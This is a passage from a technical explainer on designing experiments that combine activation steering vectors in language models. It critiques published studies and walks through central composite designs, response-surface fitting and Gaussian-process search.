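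The plan had only ten more runs than parameters, and 75 runs were never completed. The researchers dropped 63 because one option was slow and seemed to bring no benefit, and another 12 exceeded time limits. Even without that option, the full model has 212 parameters, too many for the remaining 167 runs, so the researchers could not test all the interactions jointly as planned. They instead tested one promising pair in a separate 5×4 factorial. The pair's interaction had explained about 20% of the relevant variation in the answers' faithfulness to their sources in the broad experiment. It explained only 3.3% in the follow-up, though part of that drop may be due to differences in how the two analyses grouped the data.

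A steering experiment would probably lose runs less randomly, because output is most likely to break down when several vectors are strong at once. Those runs also provide most of the information about interactions, so a steering plan needs spare runs at lower doses.

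## What experiments with combined vectors have found

Published experiments on combined steering vectors rarely include all four cells of a 2×2 design. Most compare a pair of vectors with each vector alone, at only one combination of doses. These experiments show that combining vectors often fails, but they don't establish which of several possible reasons explains the failures.

### All 171 pairs of 19 traits

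*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reports the broadest of these experiments. Zeng, Emami and Choi steered Qwen3-8B with the vectors for every pair of 19 general traits, such as evil, sycophantic, optimistic and conscientious. They added both vectors at layer 20, each at a strength of 2.5, and a judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100.

They had already tested each vector alone at a range of strengths and classified the traits by the results. A trait is "natural" if the unsteered model scores at least 70 and the strongest steering adds no more than 10 points. It is "steerable" if the unsteered score is below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. Three of the 19 traits were natural in this model and 16 were steerable.

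The label for each pair depends on how far each trait's score falls below the highest score it reached with its own vector alone. A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither has fallen by more than 20 points. It is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 while the other has fallen by more than 20 points, and destructive if both have fallen by more than 20 points.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Mean sum of the two scores |
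|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 172 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 119 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 | |

As printed, the definitions overlap and leave gaps. If both traits fall from 90 to 60, the pair is both dominant and destructive. If one trait falls from 60 to 45 and the other stays at 85, no label applies. The counts add up to 171, so either no pairs fell into these overlaps and gaps or the researchers used a further rule to classify them.

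Every destructive pair joined two traits that the model doesn't strongly express by default, such as evil and sarcastic. Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors, but part of this result follows from the definitions. A natural trait gains at most about 10 points from its vector, so a partner that only cancelled the vector would lower the score by at most about 10. To reach the 20-point cut-off, the partner has to suppress the model's default behaviour as well. By contrast, steering raised the hyperbolic trait by 42 points on average, so cancelling that vector would be more than enough.

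Each mixed pair kept at least one trait at 50 or above, which gibberish would be unlikely to score. This suggests that two vectors at full strength don't always ruin the text in this model. The study reports trait scores but not coherence scores for the pairs of steerable traits, so many of their outputs could still be broken.

### What one joint dose can show

The single-vector sweeps stopped at a strength of 2.5, so most pairs received a longer total push than any vector had delivered alone. The mean cosine between the vectors was 0.24 for destructive pairs, 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant pairs. If the two vectors are equally long, the combined pushes are 1.57, 1.50 and 1.40 times the length of one vector, respectively. The destructive pairs would then have had the longest push, and some may simply have passed the peak of an inverted U.

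Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test random vectors of matched length, so their experiment can't show whether the result comes from a clash between two traits or from a larger disturbance. A lower joint dose might also change the result, as it did in the earlier example with two copies of one vector.

The cut-offs also don't test for interaction, which is when the effect of one vector depends on the other. These invented scores are for trait A only.

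| | Vector B off | Vector B on |
|---|---|---|
| Vector A off | 40 | 10 |
| Vector A on | 80 | 50 |

Adding B to A lowers the score from 80 to 50, a large enough fall to count towards a destructive label. But B also lowers the score by 30 when A is off, so the two effects are additive on this scale. Many of the steerable traits started at low scores, where B alone could not have lowered them much, so some of the reported falls are probably interactions. Identifying them would require a judge to score each single vector's outputs for all 19 traits instead of only the trait that vector targets. This would require 361 average scores but no new combinations.

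Each pair also has only one result, with no estimate of how much it would vary if the experiment were repeated. A pair in which both traits fell by 21 points gets a different label from one in which both fell by 19, even if the difference is entirely noise. The overall pattern across the 171 pairs is therefore more reliable than any single pair's label.

### Four ways to combine writing preferences

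Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tested combinations of style vectors, such as rhetorical questions or a formal tone, in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They first tuned a layer and a coefficient for each vector, then compared four ways of applying two vectors together:

- "Orthogonalised" removes from one vector its component along the other, then adds both at their tuned strengths.
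- "Different layers" adds each vector at its own layer and tuned strength.
- "Tuned mean" averages the two vectors after multiplying each by its tuned strength.
- "Unit norm" scales both vectors to length 1, averages them and multiplies the result by one shared coefficient.

The table shows how much steering with one vector changed the trait score, in points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the coherence of the combined output on the same scale.

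| Method | Trait change, Qwen2.5-7B | Trait change, Llama-3.1-8B | Coherence, Qwen | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | −15.7 | 36.8 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | −18.9 | 40.5 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | −19.9 | 47.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | −25.7 | 97.0 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | −22.7 | 75.9 | 87.6 |

The paper describes the loss as at least 15%, but the smallest loss is 15.7 points. The single-vector scores averaged about 72 to 77, so the relative loss ranges from 22% to 52%.

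The methods also differ in dose, which makes it hard to say which one combines vectors best. The researchers had tuned each vector for the highest trait score with a mean coherence of at least 75. Many vectors were probably already close to the strength at which coherence falls below 75, so adding a second at full strength would push it below. The tuned mean halves both strengths. The unit-norm method sets its shared coefficient to twice the average vector length, and averaging two vectors halves that. Each trait is therefore steered with a coefficient equivalent to about 1, the bottom of the 1 to 5 range initially searched for individual vectors. The unit-norm method's better coherence may come mostly from this smaller dose.

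The same arithmetic could explain a unit-norm result with more vectors. When Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four on summaries and emails, coherence under this method rose as they added traits, while trait expression fell. With four vectors, each trait gets half the push it gets with two, and the total push shrinks by 29% if the vectors are at right angles. The researchers suggest raising the coefficient as the number of traits grows, which would test this explanation. With the other methods, both coherence and trait expression fell. By the fourth trait, most methods showed no trait expression or a negative score.

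### Language and conciseness

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that combined vectors often fail because researchers choose the wrong layer or strength. They built vectors to switch from English to each of nine other languages and to shorten answers. They scaled each vector to length 1 and tested it at four layers and five strengths in four Llama and Qwen models.

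Language steering worked best at the earliest tested layer (layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B), while conciseness steering usually worked best at the next one (layer 14). At the latest tested layer, language steering scored close to zero at every strength, so increasing the strength did not compensate for steering at that layer.

The researchers then added both vectors, each at its selected layer and strength. They scored the result with the harmonic mean of three measures: the share of answers in the target language, the reduction in length, and relevance to the question. One low score reduces the harmonic mean more than the ordinary average, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.70 but have a harmonic mean of 0.54. On this measure, the combination generally did worse than asking the model for a short answer in the target language, and results varied widely between languages.

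Kang and colleagues attribute the variation to overlap between the vectors, whose cosine similarity was slightly positive at late layers. This explanation is weak because they added the vectors at early and middle layers, where the cosine similarity was close to zero. They also found more overlap for languages that need more tokens, which may reflect text length instead of a shared direction. Needing more tokens could also lower some languages' conciseness scores, but this would affect prompting too, so it can't easily explain why steering did worse than prompting.

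A more direct test is also needed to show whether using separate layers helps at a given dose. This experiment didn't compare separate layers with a shared layer for the same pair of vectors, and it didn't vary the two strengths together. Subbiah and colleagues found that separate layers gave the lowest coherence of any method in Llama, but they applied the vectors at full tuned strength.

### What the angle between vectors predicts

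Researchers usually explain failed combinations by the angles between the vectors. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured these angles for conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The concise and expert vectors point partly in opposite directions (cosine −0.45), while the casual and empathetic vectors partly duplicate each other (cosine +0.46).

Adding two vectors of length 1 with cosine c moves the activation 1 + c units along each of them. To move it one unit along each, the experimenter has to multiply both vectors by 1/(1 + c), which gives a combined vector of length √(2/(1 + c)).

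| Cosine c | Movement along each vector | Length of the sum | Length needed to move 1 along both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.91 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| +0.46 | 1.46 | 1.71 | 1.17 |

Opposed vectors partly cancel, and compensating for this requires stronger steering, which may make the text incoherent. Overlapping vectors overshoot the intended effect unless the experimenter reduces their strengths.

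Unequal lengths make cancellation worse. The longest of Ghasemi and colleagues' personality vectors was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7. If two vectors with a cosine of −0.45 differed that much, and the shorter had length 1, adding both would move the activation 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26 along the shorter vector's direction, away from its trait. Lengths and angles also change with depth, and the vectors for the same two tones can be almost at right angles at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

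Making the vectors orthogonal doesn't fully solve the problem. If the experimenter keeps the concise vector and removes the expert vector's component along it, the sum moves one full unit towards concise but only 0.35 towards the original expert direction, compared with 0.55 from plain addition. The result also depends on which vector the experimenter alters. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) combines orthogonal vectors with limits on steering strength, and acknowledges that interference remains. One of its examples is warmth and sycophancy. Hardly any of the training examples are warm without being sycophantic, so the model may have few such states to steer towards, even after the vectors are separated.

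The cosines from the 171 pairs don't fit a simple rule either. Destructive pairs had the most similar vectors on average, although similar vectors should reinforce each other. At the maximum dose, that reinforcement could push both traits past their peaks, but testing this explanation would require a lower dose. The dominant pairs had an average cosine near zero, which might include a mixture of positive and negative values. This average doesn't support Kang and colleagues' suggestion that orthogonal vectors are the ones that combine well.

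### Why vectors at right angles can interact

The cosine between two steering vectors measures their overlap only at the layer where they are added. Later layers are nonlinear, so even vectors at right angles can interact. One source of interaction is the layer normalisation described earlier. Suppose an activation has length 1, steering vectors A and B each have length 0.6, and all three are at right angles to one another. If only A is added, rescaling the sum to length 1 leaves a component of 0.6/√1.36 = 0.51 along A. Adding B as well reduces that component by 11%, to 0.6/√1.72 = 0.46.

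Feed-forward layers can produce interactions in the opposite direction. For example, a unit might add its inputs and respond only to the amount above 1. If A and B each supply 0.6, neither triggers the unit on its own, but together they produce a response of 0.2. A real network has thousands of such units, and some may respond to both vectors.

These effects usually grow with the dose. In the extreme case that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe, steering is so strong that the prompt no longer affects the output. With two vectors, the output would then depend mostly on the direction of their weighted sum, so changing either strength would change the effect of both. Two vectors at a small angle to each other may have overlapping effects, but a right angle doesn't guarantee that they act independently.

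### Steering and examples in the prompt

The densest published grid for steering, by Bigelow and colleagues, combines one vector with worked examples in the prompt rather than with a second vector. The examples all showed a model answering yes-or-no questions in the style of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Bigelow and colleagues tested 33 steering strengths from −10 to +10 and 25 example counts from 0 to 128. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts.

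Their theory treats steering as a change in the model's initial belief in the persona, and the examples as evidence for it. Both add to the log-odds:

log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1 − d)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the starting log-odds, a is the effect of steering, and γ is the effect of the examples. The exponent d makes each new example count for less than the one before. The formula has no interaction term, so a unit of steering adds the same amount, a, to the log-odds whatever the value of N.

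With the invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and d = 0.5, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Examples N | α = 0 | α = 1 | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | +3 points |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| 16 | 50% | 73% | +23 points |
| 64 | 98% | 99% | +1 point |

Steering seems to interact strongly with the examples when the effect is measured in percentage points, although the two are exactly additive in log-odds. The formula also gives the number of examples needed to reach 50%, in this case (4 − α)², which is 16 without steering, 9 at α = 1 and 4 at α = 2.

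Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to 29 of the strengths, leaving out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicting the results at those strengths. The average correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. Predictions of the number of examples needed to reach 50% were less accurate in Qwen, with a correlation of 0.91.

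These correlations show that an additive formula describes the surface well, but they are a weak test for interactions. Much of the grid lies near 0% or 100%, so any model that puts the boundary in roughly the right place will correlate highly with the data. The held-out strengths also had close neighbours in the fitted data, at least between −1 and +1, where the steps were 0.1. A better test would add an interaction term, α × N^(1 − d), and check whether it improves the held-out predictions.

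The formula fails at large strengths. It predicts that the probability keeps rising towards 100%, but the observed average returned to 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. The persona's answer was "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the rest, so a model stuck on one answer would also average 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the expected S-shaped response held at strengths from about −3 to +3 for the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism personas, but only from −1.5 to +1.5 for the two about nihilism. Additivity is therefore a reasonable starting assumption within a measured range, but this experiment doesn't show that it holds for two vectors, because examples in a prompt don't add a fixed vector to the residual stream.

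### Which findings depend on the dose

Across the studies, steering towards several traits at once usually produced less of each, even when researchers chose a new strength for every combination. Ghasemi and colleagues used the largest strength that kept the text coherent. In Llama-3.2-3B, plain addition raised tone scores by 1.95 points out of 10 with one tone, 0.66 with two and 0.27 with three. The gains also shrank in their other two models. The size of the decline is uncertain because the unsteered model's average score also changed, from 3.80 with one tone to 5.06 with two and 5.22 with three. Each tone appeared equally often in all three conditions, so the judge probably scores the same text differently when rating several tones together.

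The studies agree less about whether the cosine between two vectors predicts if they can be combined. Kang and colleagues suggest that it may be a good predictor, while Zeng and colleagues consider it useful but insufficient. The studies also disagree about which method is best and whether applying the vectors at separate layers helps, but the methods they compared often delivered different doses.

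Among the experiments with two vectors, only Ghasemi and colleagues swept a joint dose. They multiplied both strengths by the same factor and averaged the results over all pairs from five personality traits in Qwen-2.5-7B. The table compares plain addition with ORBIT, which rotates activations towards both traits and then adds a smaller push. For ORBIT, the factor scales only the push, so the method still rotates the activations when the factor is zero.

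| Factor | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition, trait score (0–10) | 2.13 | 2.15 | 2.16 | 2.02 | 1.90 | 0.14 |
| Plain addition, coherence (0–100) | 92.9 | 92.5 | 90.1 | 45.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| ORBIT, trait score | 2.43 | 2.78 | 2.99 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 4.07 |
| ORBIT, coherence | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 82.2 | 56.6 | 30.5 |

Plain addition would appear harmless but useless if tested only at half strength, and would appear to destroy the text if tested only at full strength. ORBIT did better throughout the middle of the range, but it also lost coherence when the factor rose from 1 to 2. The average may also hide pairs that work at some doses. For humour and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, the trait score under plain addition peaked at twice the calibrated strength, where coherence had fallen from 92 to 73.

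Even this sweep follows a single line across the surface, because both strengths rise together. It can't show whether a pair that fails at equal strengths would work with more of one vector and less of the other.

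## Fitting and searching a response surface

To find out whether two vectors work better at unequal strengths, the experimenter has to vary the strengths independently and model the outcome as a surface. The standard model is Box and Wilson's second-degree polynomial, which has (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 coefficients for k vectors, or six for two vectors.

The calculations are easier in coded variables:

x = (α − centre) / half the range

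If the strength α_A of vector A runs from 1 to 3 and the strength α_B of vector B runs from 2 to 6, the coded variables x₁ = α_A − 2 and x₂ = (α_B − 4)/2 both run from −1 to +1. A coded value of 0 means the middle of the strength range, not zero strength.

### Central composite and Box-Behnken designs

A two-level factorial with a centre point can detect curvature but can't show which vector causes it. The central composite design solves this by adding star points, which are runs that move one vector to a low or high extreme while the others stay at their middle strengths. Two vectors need four corners and four star points. If the corners are at ±1 and the star points at ±1.41, all eight lie on a circle around the centre. This makes the design rotatable, so the precision of a prediction depends only on its distance from the centre. An experimenter who has already run the corners as a factorial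 only needs to add the star points, using the same prompts and judge.

The Box-Behnken design requires at least three vectors. With three, each outer run sets two vectors to their low or high levels and the third to its middle level. These runs lie at the midpoints of the edges of the cube formed by the three ranges (*Box-Behnken designs*, NIST statistics handbook).

The table compares the two designs to full grids. The designs' run totals include the centre runs recommended in *Comparisons of Response Surface Designs*, from the manual for the Python package pyDOE. The coefficient counts and three-level grids come from NIST's *Response surface designs*.

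| Vectors | Coefficients | Central composite | Box-Behnken | Three-level grid | Five-level grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 + 5 centre = 13 | none | 9 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 + 6 centre = 20 | 12 + 3 centre = 15 | 27 | 125 |
| 4 | 15 | 24 + 6 centre = 30 | 24 + 3 centre = 27 | 81 | 625 |
| 5 | 21 | 33 or 52 | 46 | 243 | 3,125 |

For two vectors, a central composite design needs only modestly fewer answers than a five-level grid. A five-level grid with fewer prompts per cell is a reasonable alternative, because it can reveal an abrupt change in behaviour that the central composite design's nine distinct combinations would miss. For three vectors and 200 prompts per run, the grid takes 25,000 answers and the central composite design takes 4,000.

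Industrial experimenters repeat the centre run to measure how much identical runs differ. In steering, repeating the same prompts with greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token) normally gives the same answers, so one centre run is enough, and a bootstrap over prompts can estimate the noise. Repeats are useful only with random sampling or new prompts.

### Where to put the outer points

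The tested strengths have to extend past the coherence threshold to locate it, but they should stop before the text collapses. Incoherent output wastes prompts and distorts the fit everywhere else. The runs most likely to produce gibberish are the corner where every vector is high and the star points at high strengths, so the experimenter should use a short trial of these runs to set the ranges.

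The central composite design has three versions, which differ in how they treat the limits of the tested range. Suppose two vectors of length 1, at right angles, are each applied at strengths from 0 to 4. The circumscribed version puts the corners at 0 and 4 and the star points outside them, at −0.83 and 4.83, so two of its runs subtract a vector. The face-centred version keeps the star points at 0 and 4, but tests both vectors at 4 together, a combined push of length 5.7. The inscribed version puts the star points at 0 and 4 and moves the corners in to 0.59 and 3.41, which reduces the largest push to 4.8.

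pyDOE warns that the face-centred version gives poor precision for the squared terms. That is true in comparison with the circumscribed version, which covers a wider range. Within the same limits and with five centre runs, the inscribed version is less precise still, with standard errors about 26% larger for those terms. It is worth using only if the face-centred corner would break the text. (In pyDOE's table of inscribed settings for three factors, run 7 duplicates run 5. It should read 12, 18, 18.)

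A Box-Behnken design never sets all the vectors to their maximum at once. Penn State's course notes *Box-Behnken Designs* give avoiding such extreme combinations as the usual reason for choosing it. But it predicts poorly in the corners, so it's a bad choice for testing whether three strong vectors together break the text.

### A worked example

Suppose that a central composite design on vectors A and B, with the ranges given earlier, produces these invented surfaces for a trait score and a coherence score, both out of 100:

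trait = 60 + 8x₁ + 5x₂ − 6x₁² − 4x₂² − 3x₁x₂

coherence = 85 − 10x₁ − 8x₂ − 5x₁² − 5x₂² − 4x₁x₂

The table gives the fitted scores at the nine distinct combinations.

| x₁ | x₂ | Strength of A | Strength of B | Trait | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 34 | 89 |
| +1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 56 | 77 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | 6 | 50 | 81 |
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 6 | 60 | 53 |
| −1.41 | 0 | 0.59 | 4 | 37 | 89 |
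| +1.41 | 0 | 3.41 | 4 | 59 | 61 |
| 0 | −1.41 | 2 | 1.17 | 45 | 86 |
| 0 | +1.41 | 2 | 6.83 | 59 | 64 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 60 | 85 |

This design should not extend much beyond the corner with a coherence of 53, because a score of 50 on the scale that Robertson and colleagues use describes a rambling answer that only partly makes sense.

At the peak of the trait surface, the slope is zero in both directions:

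8 − 12x₁ − 3x₂ = 0

5 − 3x₁ − 8x₂ = 0

The solution is x₁ = 49/87 = 0.56 and x₂ = 36/87 = 0.41, where the trait score is 63.3. None of the tested combinations scored above 60. For more vectors, the slopes go into a vector b and the curvatures into a matrix B, with squared terms on the diagonal and half of each interaction off it. NIST's *Single response* gives the general solution:

x* = −½ B⁻¹b

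A point with zero slope isn't always a peak. The eigenvalues of B describe how the surface bends along its natural axes, and here they solve

(−6 − λ)(−4 − λ) − 1.5² = 0

which gives −3.2 and −6.8. Both are negative, so the surface falls away in every direction and the point is a peak. Two positive values would make it a minimum, and one of each sign would make it a saddle, which rises along one axis and falls along the other. The squared terms alone can't rule out a saddle. If the interaction had been −12 instead of −3, the same squared terms would have produced one.

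The eigenvalues also show how precisely the strengths need to be set. The flatter axis, with eigenvalue −3.2, corresponds to raising B while lowering A, so the two vectors partly substitute for each other. Moving 0.5 along this axis from the peak lowers the trait score by 0.8 points, while the same move along the steeper axis, where both strengths rise together, lowers it by 1.7. An eigenvalue near zero would mean a ridge, along which many pairs of strengths work almost equally well.

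### The best point with readable text

At the trait peak, coherence is only 72.7. If the experimenter requires at least 80, the best allowed point lies on the line where coherence equals 80, at the place where moving along the line no longer raises the trait score. There the two surfaces slope in exactly opposite directions:

8 − 12x₁ − 3x₂ = μ(10 + 10x₁ + 4x₂)

5 − 3x₁ − 8x₂ = μ(8 + 4x₁ + 10x₂)

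Solving these together with coherence = 80 gives x₁ ≈ 0.31, x₂ ≈ 0.14 and μ ≈ 0.28. In the original units, the strengths are about 2.3 for A and 4.3 for B. The trait score is 62.4, so gaining 7.3 points of coherence lowers it by only 0.9 points. The multiplier μ is the rate at which the trait score falls for each further point of coherence required, and it rises as the requirement gets stricter.

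| Required coherence | x₁ | x₂ | Trait | Trait lost per extra point of coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.41 | 63.3 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 63.2 | 0.07 |
| 80 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 62.4 | 0.28 |
| 85 | 0.06 | −0.08 | 60.1 | 0.73 |

The fitted coherence surface has error, so a point with a predicted coherence of exactly 80 has roughly an even chance of actually falling below 80. If the standard error there is 1 point, aiming for a predicted 81.6 reduces that chance to about 5% but lowers the trait score by half a point.

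Many studies instead combine the outcomes into a single score before searching. Robertson and colleagues average the concept and coherence scores, which gives a point of each the same value. In the worked example, the average is highest at (−0.04, −0.15), where coherence is 86.5 but the trait score is only 58.8. *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds 1 for following an instruction, subtracts 1 for an unjustified refusal and adds up to 1 for quality. A compliant answer of no quality therefore scores the same as an excellent answer that ignores the instruction. Separate surfaces avoid such unintended trade-offs, and the experimenter can change the coherence requirement later without repeating the experiment.

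### Checking the fit

A lack-of-fit test compares the fit's errors with the noise between repeated runs. NIST illustrates it with an experiment that varied temperature and time in a chemical process over 13 runs, five of them at the centre. For the quadratic fit, the variance due to misfit was 20.0 and the variance between repeats was 43.3. The ratio is 0.46 (p = 0.725), so the test gives no evidence that the quadratic is wrong.

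This test can be weak. On the same data, a flat plane also passed (p = 0.141), even though adding the squared and interaction terms improved the fit significantly (p = 0.013). Five centre runs give too rough an estimate of noise for the test to detect a moderate misfit. In a steering experiment with thousands of prompts, the test can instead reject a quadratic for errors too small to matter. The size of the errors is therefore more useful than the p-value.

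A tougher check is to leave out one run at a time, refit the model and predict the missing result. NIST reports a predicted R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and below zero if the model predicts worse than a constant. The plane scored 0.24, the quadratic 0.67 and a cubic −0.64, even though the cubic fitted the original data slightly better than the quadratic.

Central composite designs have few runs to spare, so it's better to test new combinations as well. The experimenter can choose four or five inside the region, including the predicted best point, and record the predicted results before running those combinations on new prompts. In NIST's example, the fitted model predicted a yield of 77.6% at its best setting, and a confirmation run gave 76.5%. However, repeated runs of this process had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so a single run could not have detected even a fairly large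 error. Steering has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a rate of 60% measured on 200 prompts has a standard error of 3.5 points.

### Plateaus and sudden collapse

NIST says that industrial processes very rarely need more than a quadratic model, provided the experimenter chooses sensible limits and transformations. But steering surfaces often contain plateaus and abrupt changes that a quadratic can't fit.

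The next table uses the invented coherence curve from the discussion of breakdown. Both models are least-squares fits to the values at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The values at 5 and 10 test their predictions.

| Strength α | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 98% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 75% | 23% | 3% |
| Quadratic in percentage points | 95% | 104% | 95% | 84% | 69% | 26% | −35% |
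| Quadratic in log-odds | 98% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 77% | 22% | 1% |

The quadratic in percentage points puts the 90% limit at 4.5 instead of the true 5.0, and it predicts impossible rates at 2 and 10. On a surface, a collapse in one corner can cause errors far from that corner. If coherence at the strongest corner of the worked example were 10 instead of 53, the fitted surface would predict 76.8 at the best allowed point instead of 80, although nothing had changed there.

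One remedy is to fit a smaller region, where almost any smooth surface is close to quadratic. The textbook chapter *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* justifies this with Taylor's theorem. A quadratic through the true rates at 4, 5 and 6 is wrong by only about 0.4 points at 4.5 and 5.5. The drawback is that the fit covers only part of the range.

Modelling the log-odds is better if the outcome is a rate that can run from near 0% to near 100%. In the table, this model recovers the 90% limit almost exactly with the same number of coefficients. It still can't represent a trait that levels off at 60%, or a surface with two separate peaks. Adding cubic terms makes the model more flexible, but with three vectors it then has 20 coefficients, as many as the central composite design has runs. For irregular surfaces, a Gaussian process is usually better.

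### How a Gaussian process works

A Gaussian process assumes that nearby settings give similar results, without specifying a formula for the surface. A function called the kernel sets how quickly this similarity fades. *Steer2Adapt* uses the Matérn-5/2 kernel, in which the correlation between the outcomes at two settings a distance d apart is

r = (1 + √5 d/ρ + 5d²/(3ρ²)) exp(−√5 d/ρ)

Here ρ is a length scale that the software estimates from the data. The correlation is 0.83 at a distance of ρ/2, 0.52 at ρ and 0.14 at 2ρ.

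With a single noiseless measurement y, a prior mean m and a prior standard deviation s, the prediction is m + r(y − m), with a standard deviation of s√(1 − r²). Suppose m = 60, s = 10 and ρ = 2, and the trait score is 70 at α = 2. At that strength, the prediction is 70 with a standard deviation of 0. Further away, the prediction moves back towards 60 and the standard deviation rises towards 10. With more measurements, the model weights them by their correlations with the new setting and with each other.

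To choose the next setting, Steer2Adapt maximises the expected improvement over the best result so far, f*. For a prediction μ with standard deviation σ, this is

EI = (μ − f*) Φ(Z) + σ φ(Z), where Z = (μ − f*)/σ

and Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution and density functions. The formula favours settings that have a high prediction, high uncertainty or both.

| Candidate α | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
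| Predicted trait | 68.3 | 65.2 | 61.4 |
| Standard deviation | 5.6 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Expected improvement | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.05 |

Expected improvement selects α = 4. An experimenter who wants to map the curve should instead choose α = 6, where the fitted model's predictions are most uncertain. A search for the best setting therefore tends to leave the breakdown region poorly mapped.

Locating a breakdown limit requires a different rule. The most useful setting to test is the one whose predicted coherence is the fewest standard deviations from the threshold, because the fitted model's pass-or-fail prediction is least certain there. A sensible sequence is to start with a central composite design, fit a Gaussian process to each outcome, add runs near the uncertain parts of the limit, and use expected improvement only for the last few runs.

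### Steer2Adapt

Steer2Adapt combines five vectors at a time. For reasoning tasks, these represent the Big Five personality traits. For safety tasks, they represent fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness. It searches for the five coefficients that make the model most accurate on a given task, using 400 evaluations per random seed. The first 50 are spread evenly between the coefficient limits of −2 and 2, and it chooses the other 350 by expected improvement.

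This budget of 400 evaluations is nearly eight times the 52 runs in a full central composite design for five vectors, but each evaluation uses only 12 examples. The total of 4,800 scored examples equals 24 settings with 200 prompts each. The 12 examples are a balanced mix of questions that the unsteered model answers correctly and incorrectly. For questions the unsteered model got wrong, the objective adds points when steering raises the log-probability of the right answer, and a successful correction typically earns 1 to 3 points. For questions it got right, the objective subtracts points, for example 20 if the answer becomes wrong and 10 if the right answer's lead over the alternatives shrinks noticeably.

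These penalties make the search cautious, but they also put steps in a surface that the Matérn-5/2 kernel assumes is smooth. The fitted model can still guide a search, but it would not describe well how accuracy changes with each strength, because most of its steepest slopes come from the penalty rules.

The average improvement was 8.2% across nine tasks and three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on coding questions rose from 59.1% to 72.3%, while some other gains were under one point. The comparison with single vectors favours the combined method, because the single-vector baseline tried only 20 settings (four strengths for each of five vectors). Some of the advantage could come from the larger search.

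Another experiment in the paper, which used the safety vectors on the reasoning tasks in Llama, suggests that search alone doesn't explain most of the gain. Average accuracy over the five tasks was 61.9% without steering, 62.7% with the safety vectors and 66.9% with the personality vectors. (The safety-vector results for coding and logic are identical, including their spread, so one may be a copying error.) A single relevant vector with the full search budget would be a fairer baseline for measuring the benefit of combining vectors.

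In the paper's winning recipes, better coding went with more conscientiousness and less openness, which seems intuitive, but the best recipe for reducing bias lowered the fairness coefficient. The researchers take this as evidence that the model's safety concepts are entangled. A ridge in the surface could produce the same result, because many recipes would then score almost equally well and the search might settle on an odd one. An experimenter can check for a ridge by comparing recipes from several independent runs, or fitting a quadratic around the best point and looking for eigenvalues near zero.

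### Searching layers as well as strengths

The layer is hard to include in a polynomial because good layers can be scattered through the network. Robertson and colleagues searched for the best layer and coefficient with a tree-structured Parzen estimator instead of a Gaussian process. It proposes settings that are common among the good trials so far and rare among the bad. Each search had 50 trials over all layers and nine coefficients from 0.5 to 4.5. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so 50 trials cover about 7% of the 720 combinations.

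The researchers then restricted the search to 15 layers. They chose these before any steering, by measuring how closely the differences between contrasting examples point in the same direction at the last token of the prompt. Across three models and 20 concepts, this reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. Each run is compared with its own best score, so a search limited to poor layers could still appear fast. That seems to have been uncommon, because the final score changed by only 0.16 points out of 100 on average. But the restriction noticeably reduced performance in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

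They also report that their algorithm overtook a grid search within about 15 trials in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The grid covered every fifth layer and only the coefficients 1, 2 and 3. For 8 of the 20 concepts, the best coefficient they report for this model is above 3, so the grid could not have found it. The result is good evidence that the algorithm beats this grid, but weaker evidence that it beats grid search in general.

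Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, choose layers with a different measure, the discriminability index. It projects the training activations onto the steering vector and compares the two groups:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋)/2)

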